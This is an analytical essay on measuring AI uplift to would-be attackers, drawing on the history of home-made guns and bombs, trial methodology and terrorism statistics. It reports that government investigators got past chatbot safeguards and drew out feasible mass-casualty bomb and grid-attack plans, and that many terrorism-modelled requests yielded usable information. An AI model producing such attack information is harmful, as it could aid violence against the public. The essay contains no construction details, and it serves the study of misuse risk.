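# AI uplift and the historical record of improvised weapons

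## What does it mean to say that AI gives an attacker uplift?

In research on AI safety, uplift is how much more a person can do, or how much more harm they cause, because they have AI. The word comes up mostly in arguments about misuse, such as whether a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude makes it easier to break into a computer network, produce a pathogen or build a bomb. Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is what the same people would achieve without AI, using the tools and helpers they already have. For the weapons that worry AI developers most, the baseline is largely guesswork because so few people have tried to make them. Home-made guns and bombs have a much longer history, nearly all of it from before chatbots. Criminologists and terrorism researchers have studied who built them, how well they worked and what stopped the people who failed.

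### One claim and its meanings

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that after the investigators got past each platform's safeguards, two of the four produced information for constructing and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible.

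On the narrowest reading, the claim that a chatbot supplied bomb-making information means only that the model produced harmful text. Researchers can establish this without studying any attacker. Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent more than 2,300 requests modelled on real terrorist cases to 27 AI models, and DW reported in July 2026 that 32% of the requests yielded "genuinely usable" information. That figure describes the models' output and would be the same even if every would-be bomber already owned a manual.

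The sentence could also mean that the user learned something, which depends on what the user knew before. A stronger reading is that the user can now do something they could not do before, since a person can read an accurate account of an operation without being able to perform it. The strongest reading is that more attacks or more deaths followed. A real gain in ability may not lead to either, because the person may never act, the police may arrive first, or the attacker may have been ready to use a knife or a shop-bought gun instead. A stronger reading can also be true when a weaker one is false, since a chatbot that teaches a plotter nothing might still add to the harm by saving weeks of work.

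Most published testing stays close to the narrow reading. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to draw harmful output from a model, stops as soon as the harmful text appears, and that reports seldom measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search. They want researchers to test whether a model meaningfully increases the harmful actions its users can perform. This is the sense of "uplift" worth debating, and it cannot be determined from a transcript.

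### Uplift over what?

In January 2025 a man set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. The police said he had used ChatGPT to help him build a device. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told CBS News that the chatbot had responded with information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. Both statements can be true, because the police were describing what the man did with AI and OpenAI was describing what he could have found without it. The statements differ in their comparator, which is the non-AI help that a test or argument measures AI against: a search engine, a manual, a human mentor, or nothing.

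The choice can change the answer. In an example with invented numbers, three groups of 100 people attempt the same difficult workshop task with the same advice from a chatbot.

| Help they already have | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI added | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Search engine | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Experienced mentor | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

People with no other help gain a lot from a chatbot. People with a search engine gain less because they have already found most of what the chatbot would tell them. People with a mentor also gain less, because the mentor knows all of it and can check and correct their work. A "sixfold uplift" measured against having no help is accurate, but it applies to very few people in 2026, since almost everyone has a search engine.

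The last two columns show uplift as a ratio and as a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, because it has no units and so can be compared across very different tasks. When the baseline is zero, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that AI has made an incapable person capable, which calls for the closest scrutiny. But the ratio can mislead, because going from one success in a million to six in a million is also sixfold. A zero in a small trial may also not be a true zero. If none of 20 volunteers succeeds unaided, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the usual 95% standard. The difference is safer for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people trying gives the number of extra attacks.

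OpenAI's reply settles the Las Vegas case only if information was what the man lacked. GAO also conceded that the information in its tests "wasn't new", but added that the platforms had turned it into viable plans within hours, work that would otherwise take weeks or months. Compared with a search engine, the platforms might therefore provide no uplift in information but a large uplift in speed. How much the speed matters depends on whether lack of time was what stopped people from attacking, which no one can determine by testing a chatbot.

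### The half of the sum that nobody sees

For a single person the formula is simple:

uplift = outcome with AI − outcome without AI

The outcome might be the chance of ending up with a working device, the time it takes, or the number of people hurt. When an attacker has used a chatbot, investigators can often establish the outcome with its help. To establish the outcome without it, they would need the same attacker, with the same grievance and the same money, to repeat the attempt without the chatbot. Statisticians call this missing outcome the counterfactual, and it can never be observed for a real attacker.

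Case counts are therefore weaker evidence of uplift than they seem. Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova (2026), of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, have identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Each case shows what a plotter did with AI, but not what he would have done without it. The count includes plotters who asked a chatbot what they would otherwise have typed into a search engine, as well as any who would have got nowhere without AI.

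Researchers can estimate what people would have done without AI for groups, though not for individuals. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, so the group without it shows roughly how the other group would have done without it too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) arranges 33 guidelines for such trials under five questions that readers should ask about any trial: Does the outcome measure the ability that matters, or something easier to score? Could anything besides AI explain the difference, such as members of the control group secretly using a chatbot? Do the results apply to other people, tasks and models? Is the statistical evidence strong enough? Can outsiders check the work?

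Uplift to attackers is hard to study mainly because it is difficult to measure the relevant outcomes and to know whether results carry over to real attacks. Experimenters can't recruit terrorists or ask volunteers to build a bomb, so they use safe stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend showing that a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that an average effect near zero can hide large gains in a subgroup. Attackers are a tiny and unusual subgroup of the public, so an average over students or office workers may overstate or understate AI's effect on them.

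The two works differ on which error is worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a strict threshold (a p-value below 0.005) for new causal claims about AI, arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the conventional 0.05, want trials large enough to catch a dangerous effect 95% of the time, and would be lenient about statistical corrections that could hide one. They consider it worse to overlook a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold than to raise a false alarm. A trial that found uplift at p = 0.02 would be grounds for worry on the second view and merely suggestive on the first. Both views are statistically defensible, and the choice between them depends on how the reader means to use the result. This choice explains some of the disputes over trials that appear to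 be about facts.

### From marginal risk to uplift

The same comparison entered AI policy as "marginal risk". In early 2024, the debate was about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and no developer can recall. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics and defenders of open models should both discuss marginal risk, meaning how much these models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already create. An open model that repeats biology available on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk rather than adding to it.

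The procedure proposed by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show added risk.

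A new tool can pose considerable marginal risk even when the capability is old, although some readers took the concept to be a sceptic's way of answering every warning with "but that's on the internet". In one of the paper's examples, people had long been able to fake sexual images of others with Photoshop. Kapoor and colleagues still found considerable marginal risk from open image models, because these let people without skill produce such images of specific individuals. An existing tool reduces the uplift from a new one only to the extent that people could actually use it.

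The baseline for measuring uplift can also shift over time. If each new model is judged only by what it adds to the models already available, every release can pass while the total uplift grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small marginal increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. For example, seven releases that each raise an attacker's chances by a tenth over the last would nearly double them. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline. Its threshold for serious biological and chemical risk, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concerns meaningful help to novices relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework that contains this threshold as the foundation of its approach. A fixed baseline is suited to measuring what AI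 as a whole has changed, but it is less useful for deciding whether to withhold one model, because that decision depends on what attackers would use instead.

Other definitions are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose threshold is "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, and objects that the developer never says how much is material. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, that Britain's AI Safety Institute has used the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI, and that OpenAI has occasionally used it for improvement from one model version to the next. The meaning of "baseline" also varies, with some writers using it for a measurement of the same people before they get AI and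 others for a separate group that never gets it.

One paper proposes replacing "uplift" with "treatment effect" because "uplift" assumes that AI helps. The objection has some merit. In the laboratory study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the AI gave volunteers false details about their equipment and left them badly confused. Still, "uplift" is now the common term, and it is harmless as long as it can include zero or negative effects.

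The paper's template for an uplift claim is more useful. A claim should state who attempted what, which AI they had, how much their results changed and with what margin of error, compared with what, over what period, and how far the finding generalizes. GAO's result supplies some of this, including the AI used and the time taken, which was under twelve hours for each platform. But the users were government investigators, and the outcome was only a written plan. The result is strong evidence that safeguards fail, but it leaves out most of what is needed to measure uplift to a would-be bomber. Such gaps are common. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, notes that most current evaluations of open models still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

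### Why guns and bombs make a useful baseline

An improvised weapon is a gun or bomb that someone makes outside industry from whatever is available. The broadest term for such guns is "craft-produced", which covers guns made by hand or in a small workshop, from crude to near-factory quality. A zip gun is a crude one that usually fires a single shot. A converted gun is a factory-made object, such as a blank-firing pistol, that someone has altered to fire live ammunition. An improvised explosive device, or IED, is a home-made bomb, and a precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that can also be turned into an explosive. These distinctions matter for uplift because the weapons require different skills and purchases, so AI could help a good deal with one and hardly at all with another.

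There are enough cases of these weapons to calculate base rates. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group over a defined period. The definition matters because the number of bombs that failed per hundred attempted bombings is a different measure from the number of bombings per million residents per year. Most of the record predates chatbots, so it describes attackers who certainly had no AI. Instructions were public for much of that time, first in print and then online. The record can therefore test the comparator OpenAI appealed to after Las Vegas, which is what people can do with information that is already public.

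The historical record is an imperfect guide to how often attackers would succeed without AI. Police and researchers know much more about people who were caught or who attacked than about those who gave up, so success rates among known cases probably overstate the chances of the average person who starts. Comparing the years before and after chatbots also provides weaker evidence than a randomized trial, since laws, policing and tools such as 3D printers changed over the same period.

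Attacks are also rare, which makes a rise hard to detect. If a country averages four bombings a year and AI raises the average to five, random variation from year to year will be large compared with the increase. It would take about fifteen years of counting to have a 50% chance of telling the rise from luck at the usual 95% standard. A 25% increase in bombings is serious harm, but neither a flat-looking graph in 2026 nor one bad year could show whether it had happened.

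## How common are home-made guns, and who makes and uses them?

No one knows how many home-made guns exist worldwide, but two studies give a rough idea of the scale. The first is *Beyond State Control* (Hays and Jenzen-Jones, 2018), a report for the Small Arms Survey. Hays and Jenzen-Jones inspected dozens of weapons, held more than 20 interviews in eight countries with police, soldiers, tribal leaders and members of armed groups, and used a database kept by the consultancy that Jenzen-Jones directs. They wrote that the world total is "doubtless in the millions" but that they lacked the data for a proper estimate.

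*Unregulated Production* (Vecchioni, 2024) reports the results of a questionnaire that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, sent to every UN member state. Eighty states replied, and 58 said that people made or used craft-produced guns in their country. Handguns were the most commonly reported type (44 states), followed by shotguns (38) and rifles (29). Only 15 states reported sub-machine guns or machine guns.

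The survey shows that home-made guns are widespread, but not how common they are. A country where police had found a single converted pistol counts the same as Ghana, where by one estimate gunsmiths make about 200,000 illegal guns a year. More than half of the UN's members didn't reply, and governments with a problem may have been more likely to do so. Vecchioni also uses "craft production" more broadly than Hays and Jenzen-Jones do. She includes converted guns and reactivated ones, which are real guns that were disabled and later restored. That makes a large difference in Europe, where states mostly reported conversion and reactivation. States in Africa and Latin America more often reported guns made from scratch.

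### Three large percentages

Three of Hays and Jenzen-Jones's key findings make home-made guns seem more common than they are. They report that home-made guns made up 80% of guns used in crime in the UK in 2011 and 2012, 48% of sub-machine guns recovered in São Paulo in the same years, and 98% of guns confiscated from robbery suspects in Indonesia in 2013.

The British figure is the most striking one Hays and Jenzen-Jones give for a rich country, but it combines improvised, craft-produced and converted guns. They treat converted guns as a separate category and exclude them from the rest of their study. They don't give the split between the three types or the number of guns, and their source is a 2016 interview with one intelligence official. The official may well have been right, but outsiders can't check the figure.

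The São Paulo figure rests on much better data. *De onde vêm as armas do crime* (Langeani, Baird and Risso, 2013) covers all 14,488 guns and gun-like objects that the city's police ballistics laboratory received in 2011 and 2012. Only 231 were high-powered weapons, and about 83 of those were sub-machine guns, so the 48% that were home-made amounts to about 40 guns. Nearly all of these carried similar false markings, which led Langeani and colleagues to suspect that a single clandestine factory had made them. Craft-made guns were 0.4% of everything the laboratory received, or about 58 items in two years. In a city of roughly 11 million people, that is about one seized craft-made gun per 400,000 residents per year.

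The Indonesian figure comes from a spokesman for the Jakarta city police, so it covers Jakarta and not the whole country. *Most armed robbers use homemade guns* (The Jakarta Post, 2013) quotes him without giving a count of guns. A share that rounds to 98% needs at least 40 guns (39 out of 40), but the police said that day that they had recorded only 23 robberies with guns so far that year. The spokesman may have had a longer period in mind, or he may have meant "nearly all". The figure's precision is spurious, but in either case home-made guns would still be the normal weapon of Jakarta's armed robbers, which is a remarkable finding.

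Other places report smaller shares. Hays and Jenzen-Jones cite 20% of the guns that provincial police seized in Buenos Aires in 2014, 15% in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, and at least 10% of those from serious crime investigations in New South Wales. Even an accurate share of seizures can't be used to work out how many home-made guns exist. The share rises if police raid a workshop, or if factory guns become scarcer while the number of home-made ones stays the same. Indonesian police told Antara News that they had seized 3,000 guns in raids on domestic makers, enough to outnumber the guns in any count based on robberies. Police probably also undercount home-made guns, because they sometimes mistake a good copy for the factory gun it imitates and record it under that brand.

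Counts of shootings avoid some of these problems, and Britain now has one. BBC's *Converted handguns fired more than 'real' weapons in UK crimes* reports that in 2023 police recorded 64 incidents in which someone fired a converted handgun, against 42 with a factory-made handgun. Converted handguns killed four people and seriously injured 17. They accounted for about 60% of handgun shootings that year, and there was about one such shooting per million residents. London's Metropolitan Police said converted blank-firers also made up about 46% of the weapons it seized in one year, according to GB News' *Majority of firearms used in UK gun crime come from overseas*. Guns made from scratch remain much rarer. In 2022 British police investigated 17 cases involving 3D-printed guns or parts, according to RUSI's *Firearms in the UK*. The British record therefore mainly covers people who start with most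 of a working gun rather than raw materials.

### Zip guns in American cities

Teenagers in American street gangs made zip guns in the 1940s and 1950s. A 1949 photograph in the Brooklyn Eagle shows several held by the district attorney, which the caption links to a murder and other crimes. Hays and Jenzen-Jones report that the know-how spread quickly from gang to gang and city to city, and that several states passed laws aimed at these guns. The guns were very inaccurate and often injured the person firing them. They were probably less common than their reputation suggests. *Street Gangs Turn from 'Rumbles' to Wanton Crime* (U.S. News & World Report, 1975) described the gangs of the 1950s and 1960s as having fought mainly with fists, clubs, chains and perhaps knives.

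Zip guns had largely disappeared by the early 1970s. Almost every gang in the Bronx could find a factory-made gun for each member, according to Longform's *East Bronx Story*, a 1972 magazine report. An Office of Justice Programs summary of a national study of youth gangs reports that an "extraordinary increase" in the availability and use of guns was probably the most important development affecting gang violence in that decade.

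The obvious explanation is that cheap handguns had become easy to get. *The Failure Of Federal Gun Control*, a 1971 article hostile to the law it discussed, put the number of privately owned handguns at 24 million, with another 2.5 million added each year. A teenager who could buy a cheap revolver had little reason to carry a home-made single-shot gun that might injure his own hand.

But the gangs had also changed. In 1968 New York's police told reporters that gangs were no longer a problem, according to NZPA-Reuter's *New York Gangs Disappear*, and many of the teenagers who might once have joined them had turned to drugs. A review in The Village Voice of Eric Schneider's history of the gangs also credits heroin with ending the post-war gang culture. The gangs' decline could explain why zip guns became rarer in the 1960s, since fewer people wanted any weapon for gang fights, but not why zip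 guns didn't return when the gangs did. The supply of factory guns explains that better.

Teenagers stopped making zip guns around 1965 because they had something better. Thousands of them knew how to make one, or knew someone who did, and that knowledge didn't disappear, so a lack of knowledge explains neither the rise nor the fall of zip guns.

### Do people switch when guns become scarce?

The zip gun's decline is an example of substitution, in which people switch weapons when cost, access or ease changes. Gun laws could cause substitution in the other direction, away from factory guns. Criminologists who see offenders as weighing advantages and drawbacks expect some of those who can't get a factory gun to look for another weapon. A law then prevents more harm if robbers switch to toy pistols, which can't shoot anybody, than if they switch to home-made sub-machine guns, which leave them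 as dangerous as before.

Hays and Jenzen-Jones believe that strict laws in many developed countries have encouraged the use of home-made guns. Evidence from Britain and São Paulo fits this view. A forensic specialist at Britain's national ballistics service told the BBC that the use of original weapons was falling while the use of converted ones was rising. In São Paulo, Langeani and colleagues found that sub-machine guns were scarce on the illegal market and inferred that criminals had begun to organise their own production as a result.

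The same city also provides the best evidence that home-made guns did not replace factory-made ones on a large scale. Brazil tightened its gun law in 2003, and seizures by São Paulo's police fell from about 13,000 guns a year between 2000 and 2003 to fewer than 6,000 in 2012. If home-made guns had filled that gap of more than 7,000 a year, the laboratory would have received far more of them than the 29 or so it did each year. More than a quarter of all the items it received were imitation guns, almost half of which police had taken from robberies. Langeani and colleagues suggest that robbers chose imitations partly because real guns were harder to get and partly because the law punished carrying a fake more lightly.

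This evidence has its own weaknesses. Langeani and colleagues work for Instituto Sou da Paz, which campaigns for gun control, and the number of guns seized depends on police effort as well as on how many guns there are. Homicides in the city also fell by more than 70% in roughly the decade after the law, so some people may have stopped wanting guns. Still, these problems are too small to explain the gap between 7,000 and 29. Most people who lost access to a factory gun did not make or buy a home-made one. A small group did, because they wanted a particular weapon badly enough to pay for a workshop.

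Any estimate of AI's effect has to account for substitution, because the harm AI adds depends on what people would otherwise have carried. Suppose a chatbot enabled 100 more people to build a working gun. If 90 of them would otherwise have bought one illegally, the extra harm comes mainly from the other ten. If all 100 would have carried an imitation, the extra harm is much larger. The São Paulo figures suggest that the second situation is realistic for robbers in a city where real guns have become scarce, though it clearly wasn't for American gang members in the 1970s.

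### Who makes the guns

Lone amateurs come up more often than other makers in discussions of AI, and their guns are usually the crudest. They work at home with few tools, and Hays and Jenzen-Jones found that most of their guns are single-shot. Many are hobbyists who never intend to hurt anyone. In Vecchioni's survey, reports of enthusiasts making guns came mainly from Western countries.

Trained gunsmiths probably make far more guns than amateurs do. Families pass down the trade in Ghana, in Danao in the Philippines and in Darra Adam Khel in Pakistan. When the Philippine army collected more than a quarter of a million illegally made guns in 1972, almost 60% of them had come from Danao. Most of these craftsmen make guns for a living, and many of their customers are hunters or people who want to protect themselves.

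Criminal workshops use similar skills, or industrial machines, to make guns for the illegal market. In 2002, police in São Paulo closed one that made about 50 sub-machine guns a month. In Ecuador in 2022, police and Interpol broke up a group that assembled about five rifles a week, partly from components bought in gun shops in Miami. Vecchioni's account shows that this operation was far from improvised, since the group had suppliers, couriers, machines and a distribution network across several countries.

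Insurgents have often had people and buildings but nowhere to buy guns. Under German occupation, the Polish resistance made about 755 sub-machine guns of one design in an underground workshop in Warsaw. Hays and Jenzen-Jones found that modern armed groups mostly capture their small arms or receive them from sponsors, and reserve their workshops for mortars and launchers, which are harder to capture or smuggle. They usually switch to factory weapons as soon as they can. Aum Shinrikyo had money and members in the 1990s, but its plan to mass-produce rifles yielded almost nothing.

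These groups differ most in where they get their skill, and therefore in what AI could add. A village gunsmith learned from his father, while a gang can hire someone. According to RUSI, skilled "armourers" have been important suppliers to British organised crime for at least a decade. People who work alone and know no criminals are the most likely to lack skill. The British police service ProtectUK notes that home manufacture could let such a person get a gun without approaching a criminal or risking an illegal import, but that converted guns usually still require some criminal contact or some skill.

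### Where skill was scarce and where price decided

Prices give some idea of where skill is scarce. The prices below are from Hays and Jenzen-Jones, except the Jakarta price, which is from The Jakarta Post.

| Place | Type of gun | Approximate price (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| India | Single-shot pistol | 8–15 |
| Ghana, 2001–02 | Smoothbore gun | 60, rising to 150 |
| Jakarta, 2013 | Home-made gun from an air-rifle maker | 410–510 |
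| Philippines | Sub-machine gun | 300 |
| Australia | Sub-machine gun, including smuggled Philippine ones | 3,700–11,200 |
| São Paulo, 2002 | Sub-machine gun | 2,500 |

Gunsmiths in Ghana could finish a gun in anywhere from 12 hours to a week, and when demand rose, the price more than doubled in 14 months. Plenty of people there already knew how to make guns, and demand determined how many they made, so more advice would have changed little. Similarly, robbers in Jakarta didn't need to understand gunmaking, because air-rifle makers in the West Javan village of Cipacing would sell or even rent them a gun. The makers took these orders because guns paid better than air rifles.

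The Philippine and Australian prices are the most useful pair to compare because they can refer to the same kind of gun, which sells for 12 to 37 times as much in Australia. The maker's skill can't explain the difference, since a Danao gunsmith has already supplied it for $300. Hays and Jenzen-Jones attribute the high price to strict laws and higher incomes. The high price also suggests that few people in Australia were both able and willing to make such guns, or they would have undercut the smugglers. We can't tell from the price alone whether ability or willingness was lacking, because a machinist with the skill may still decide that the money isn't worth the risk of prison.

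Some buyers in Brazil have paid a large premium for home-made guns to avoid regulation. The São Paulo workshop charged more than double the market value of better, legally made guns. In 2017, a gang in Santa Catarina also charged about twice the price of a conventional equivalent, and a police investigator explained that there were no restrictions on who could buy.

Terrorists could hire gunmakers in the same market as robbers. A gunmaker near Cipacing told VICE's *Welcome to the Indonesian Village That Builds Guns* that terrorist groups began placing many orders around 2002. In September 2013 police arrested two men accused of making guns there for suspected terrorists, according to The Jakarta Post's *Police arrest alleged illegal gun makers suppliers* (2013). Yet International Crisis Group's *Illicit Arms in Indonesia* (2010) counted only about twenty people killed by terrorist gunfire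 in the previous decade, more than half of them police officers. The Bali bombings of October 2002 alone killed 202. A would-be attacker could hire a gunsmith for a few hundred dollars, so a shortage of people who could make guns probably does not explain why terrorist shootings killed so few.

For most of the world's users of home-made guns, the alternative to a chatbot is a craftsman with years of practice, so a chatbot offers little uplift. Lack of skill is more likely to be the obstacle for someone in a country such as Britain, Germany, Australia or Japan who has no criminal contacts and can't legally buy a gun. Few such people also want to kill, but some of those who do are lone attackers.

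### Halle and Nara

Two lone attackers of this kind used home-made guns in the years just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with very different results.

On 9 October 2019, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, a 27-year-old man tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, where about 50 people were praying, but the door held. He shot a passer-by dead in the street and then killed a man in a nearby kebab shop. His guns failed repeatedly, which allowed some of the people he aimed at to escape. He told the court that he began arming himself after large numbers of refugees arrived in 2015, which would mean he prepared for about four years, though not continuously. In December 2020 the Higher Regional Court in Naumburg convicted him of two murders and dozens of attempted murders and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

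On 8 July 2022 a 41-year-old man killed Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister of Japan, with a home-made gun as Abe gave a campaign speech in Nara. He approached Abe from behind and fired twice from a few metres away, missing with the first shot. The gunman had served for about three years in Japan's navy. He had tried to buy a gun online, and when that failed he spent more than a year making and testing several. The Nara District Court sentenced him to life imprisonment in January 2026.

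People can cite Halle as evidence that home-made guns are a minor threat and Nara as evidence that they are a serious one, but the attackers had different tasks, and a gun good enough for Nara would have been a poor weapon in Halle. The man in Halle needed to get through a locked door and then keep firing at many people. The gunman in Nara needed to hit one person at close range, from a direction that nobody was guarding properly. Japan's National Police Agency reviewed the killing and concluded that better protection would probably have prevented it.

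Halle is therefore weaker evidence about home-made guns than it first seems. The guns' failures probably saved lives in the street and the kebab shop, but the door protected the congregation, and it might also have stopped a man with a factory rifle. The attacker wanted to show that home-made weapons work, so his choice of weapon isn't good evidence that he had no alternative. The Nara gunman's choice is better evidence of substitution, because he started making guns only after trying to buy one.

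The Nara case shows that a determined amateur with more than a year to spare could build a lethal gun without a chatbot. In a case like that, AI might save months or make no difference. The case doesn't show how often such amateurs succeed, and those who give up rarely leave a court record.

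## How often do improvised bombs work, and how deadly are they?

Home-made bombs are better documented than home-made guns, because their use usually leads to an explosion, a bomb-disposal report or a court case. The most useful baseline counts start when the bomber plants, throws or posts the device, which may then fail to explode, explode without killing anyone, or kill. Police stop most plots before that point, and those plots provide little evidence of whether the bomb would have worked. Results also depend on the bomber, because an insurgent group may plant thousands of bombs and learn from each one, while a lone amateur usually gets one attempt.

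### Terrorist bombs in US federal cases

The best count for lone attackers and small cells is in *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* (Benda and Doctor, 2025). Benda and Doctor searched press releases from all 94 federal court districts, then court records, and found 110 cases between 2009 and 2024. Each case had a named suspect, a clear terrorist motive, a target in the United States, and a credible plan or attempt to build or use an IED. They excluded hoaxes, arson, bombings without an ideological motive, and investigations that ended without a federal charge.

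Police and intelligence agencies foiled 80% of these plots before the attack began. About 11% succeeded, and 9% failed for technical or operational reasons. Those percentages imply about 12 successes and 10 failures, so roughly 55% of attempted attacks succeeded. With only 22 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from about 35% to 73%.

The success rate also depends on which plots count as foiled and which as failed. In 2011 a white supremacist left a bomb on the route of a Martin Luther King parade in Spokane, Washington. It was found less than an hour before the parade, and the authorities disarmed it. In 2018 a man mailed 16 devices to elected officials and others, a plot that Benda and Doctor describe as thwarted by law enforcement. Both men had already planted or mailed their bombs. If both cases are among the foiled plots, counting them as attempts instead would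 lower the success rate to 50%.

Charges also give a skewed sample of bombs. Prosecutors can't charge bombers who die in their own attacks or whom the police never identify, and the bombs in these missing cases tend to be ones that worked. Some failures may be missing too, because a device that fails in an empty place may never be noticed. Some charges are no evidence of bomb-making skill. The man the FBI arrested in Portland, Oregon, in 2010 had tried to set off what he believed was a vehicle bomb, which is evidence of his intent but not of his ability to build one. In 38 of the 110 cases, the suspects had acquired materials but had not got far enough for Benda and Doctor to tell how they meant to deliver a bomb.

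The same limits apply to the study's finding that cases rose from two in 2022 to a record 16 in 2024. If the underlying rate had been steady at about seven a year, the chance of seeing a year that high in a 16-year period would have been only about 3%, so something probably changed. There may have been more plotters, police may have looked harder, or prosecutors may have brought more federal charges. Since police foil most of the plots that end in charges, a rise in charges isn't evidence that more bombs worked. The rise came soon after the release of ChatGPT, but that timing doesn't show that AI caused it.

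These figures limit how many successful bombings AI could add by making terrorists' bombs more reliable. If all ten or so failures had worked, the United States would have had fewer than one more successful terrorist bombing a year over the 16 years. AI could add more by drawing in people who would otherwise never try, or by helping more plots reach the point of an attempt, but a failure rate doesn't measure either effect.

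### Guns have killed more people than bombs

A bomb that reaches its target still usually kills fewer people than a gun attack. In *Use of Firearms in Terrorist Attacks* (2017), Tessler, Mooney and colleagues examined 2,817 attacks between 2002 and 2016 in the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They used the Global Terrorism Database, which covers violence by non-state actors who use fear to pursue political, economic, religious or social goals. Attackers used firearms in fewer than 10% of these attacks, but firearms accounted for about 55% of the deaths, according to UW Medicine's *Firearms are most lethal weapons in U.S. terrorist attacks*. Lincoln Daily News reported 1,031 deaths in total.

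More recent American figures come from *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2025), a report by START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland. It covers 1,306 plots and attacks from January 2023 to July 2024, including terrorism, planned hate crimes, and school and workplace violence. START counts an attack as successful if the attacker deployed the weapon, even if it hurt nobody. In the table, the averages for Western countries are from Newshub's *Terror attacks using guns kill more people, study finds* (2017), and the American figures are START's or calculated from them.

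| | Firearms | Explosives |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks, Western countries, 2002–16 | Under 10% | 49% |
| Deaths per attack, Western countries, 2002–16 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| US plots and attacks, January 2023 to July 2024 | 745 | 115 |
| Share of these that succeeded | 42.4% | 26.1% |
| Victims killed | About 236 | 5 or fewer |

The last figure for explosives is an upper limit. Attacks with weapons other than firearms killed 35 victims, and START attributes 30 of those deaths to sharp objects and vehicles. That leaves five deaths for bombs, arson, chemicals and everything else. About 30 attacks with explosives succeeded in this period, so most of them killed no one.

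Guns also failed much less often. Of the 338 people or groups who tried to carry out an attack with a firearm, 22, or about 7%, failed because of a malfunction or an operational error. The equivalent figure for bombs in the federal cases is about 45%. The two datasets cover different crimes and years, but those differences can't easily explain so large a gap. START's Michael Jensen said in Quartz's *America's lone-wolf terrorists are unpredictable in almost every regard* that attackers who use bombs are "leaving a lot to chance."

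An attacker who switched from a bomb to a gun would not necessarily kill five times as many people. START's *Terrorist attacks involving firearms more likely to be lethal than other types* notes that bombers sometimes intend only to damage property, while attackers with guns more often intend to kill. The Western data also include organised groups such as the Basque separatists ETA, who often phoned in warnings. The figure of 2.2 deaths per attack doesn't show how deadly home-made guns are, because the deadliest shootings of the period, including those in Paris in 2015, involved factory-made weapons.

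A few disasters raise the average for explosives. Organised cells killed about 190 people on trains in Madrid in 2004 and 52 people in London in 2005. These two attacks account for more than 40% of the deaths implied by the average of 0.4, which would be about 0.2 without them. Lone amateurs have also occasionally killed several people with a bomb. On 22 July 2011 a Norwegian man killed eight people in Oslo with a home-made bomb, then killed far more with guns in an attack on a youth camp on the island of Utøya, where 69 people died.

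Where guns are easy to get, more attackers use them. Attackers in the United States used firearms in just over 20% of 329 attacks, the highest share of any country in the study, according to HIPRC's *New research on guns, terrorism finds troubling implications for U.S*. The share is much higher in START's later data because they include many shootings that the Global Terrorism Database would not count as terrorism. *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Kane, 2026) extends START's record to 2,976 plots and attacks through the end of 2025. Firearms featured in nearly 57% of them, followed by incendiary devices and then explosives, according to HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S*.

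### The official count of American bombings

Most American bombings never appear in a terrorism database. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) collects reports of bombings whatever the motive. ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report* lists 254 bombings for that year, 15% fewer than in 2024. Of these, 92 involved an IED, or about one per 3.7 million residents. Most of the rest involved explosives that ATF doesn't class as IEDs, such as fireworks and commercial explosives. State and local agencies report voluntarily, so the true numbers are probably higher.

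These figures can't show how often bombs work, because ATF counts an incident as a bombing only if something exploded. Older reports by its United States Bomb Data Center listed attempted bombings separately, which made failures easier to see. The 2025 report also lists 690 incidents in which the authorities recovered IEDs. The 92 explosions make up 12% of the combined 782 incidents, but that isn't the success rate of home-made bombs, because police may find a device in a house before its maker has tried to use it.

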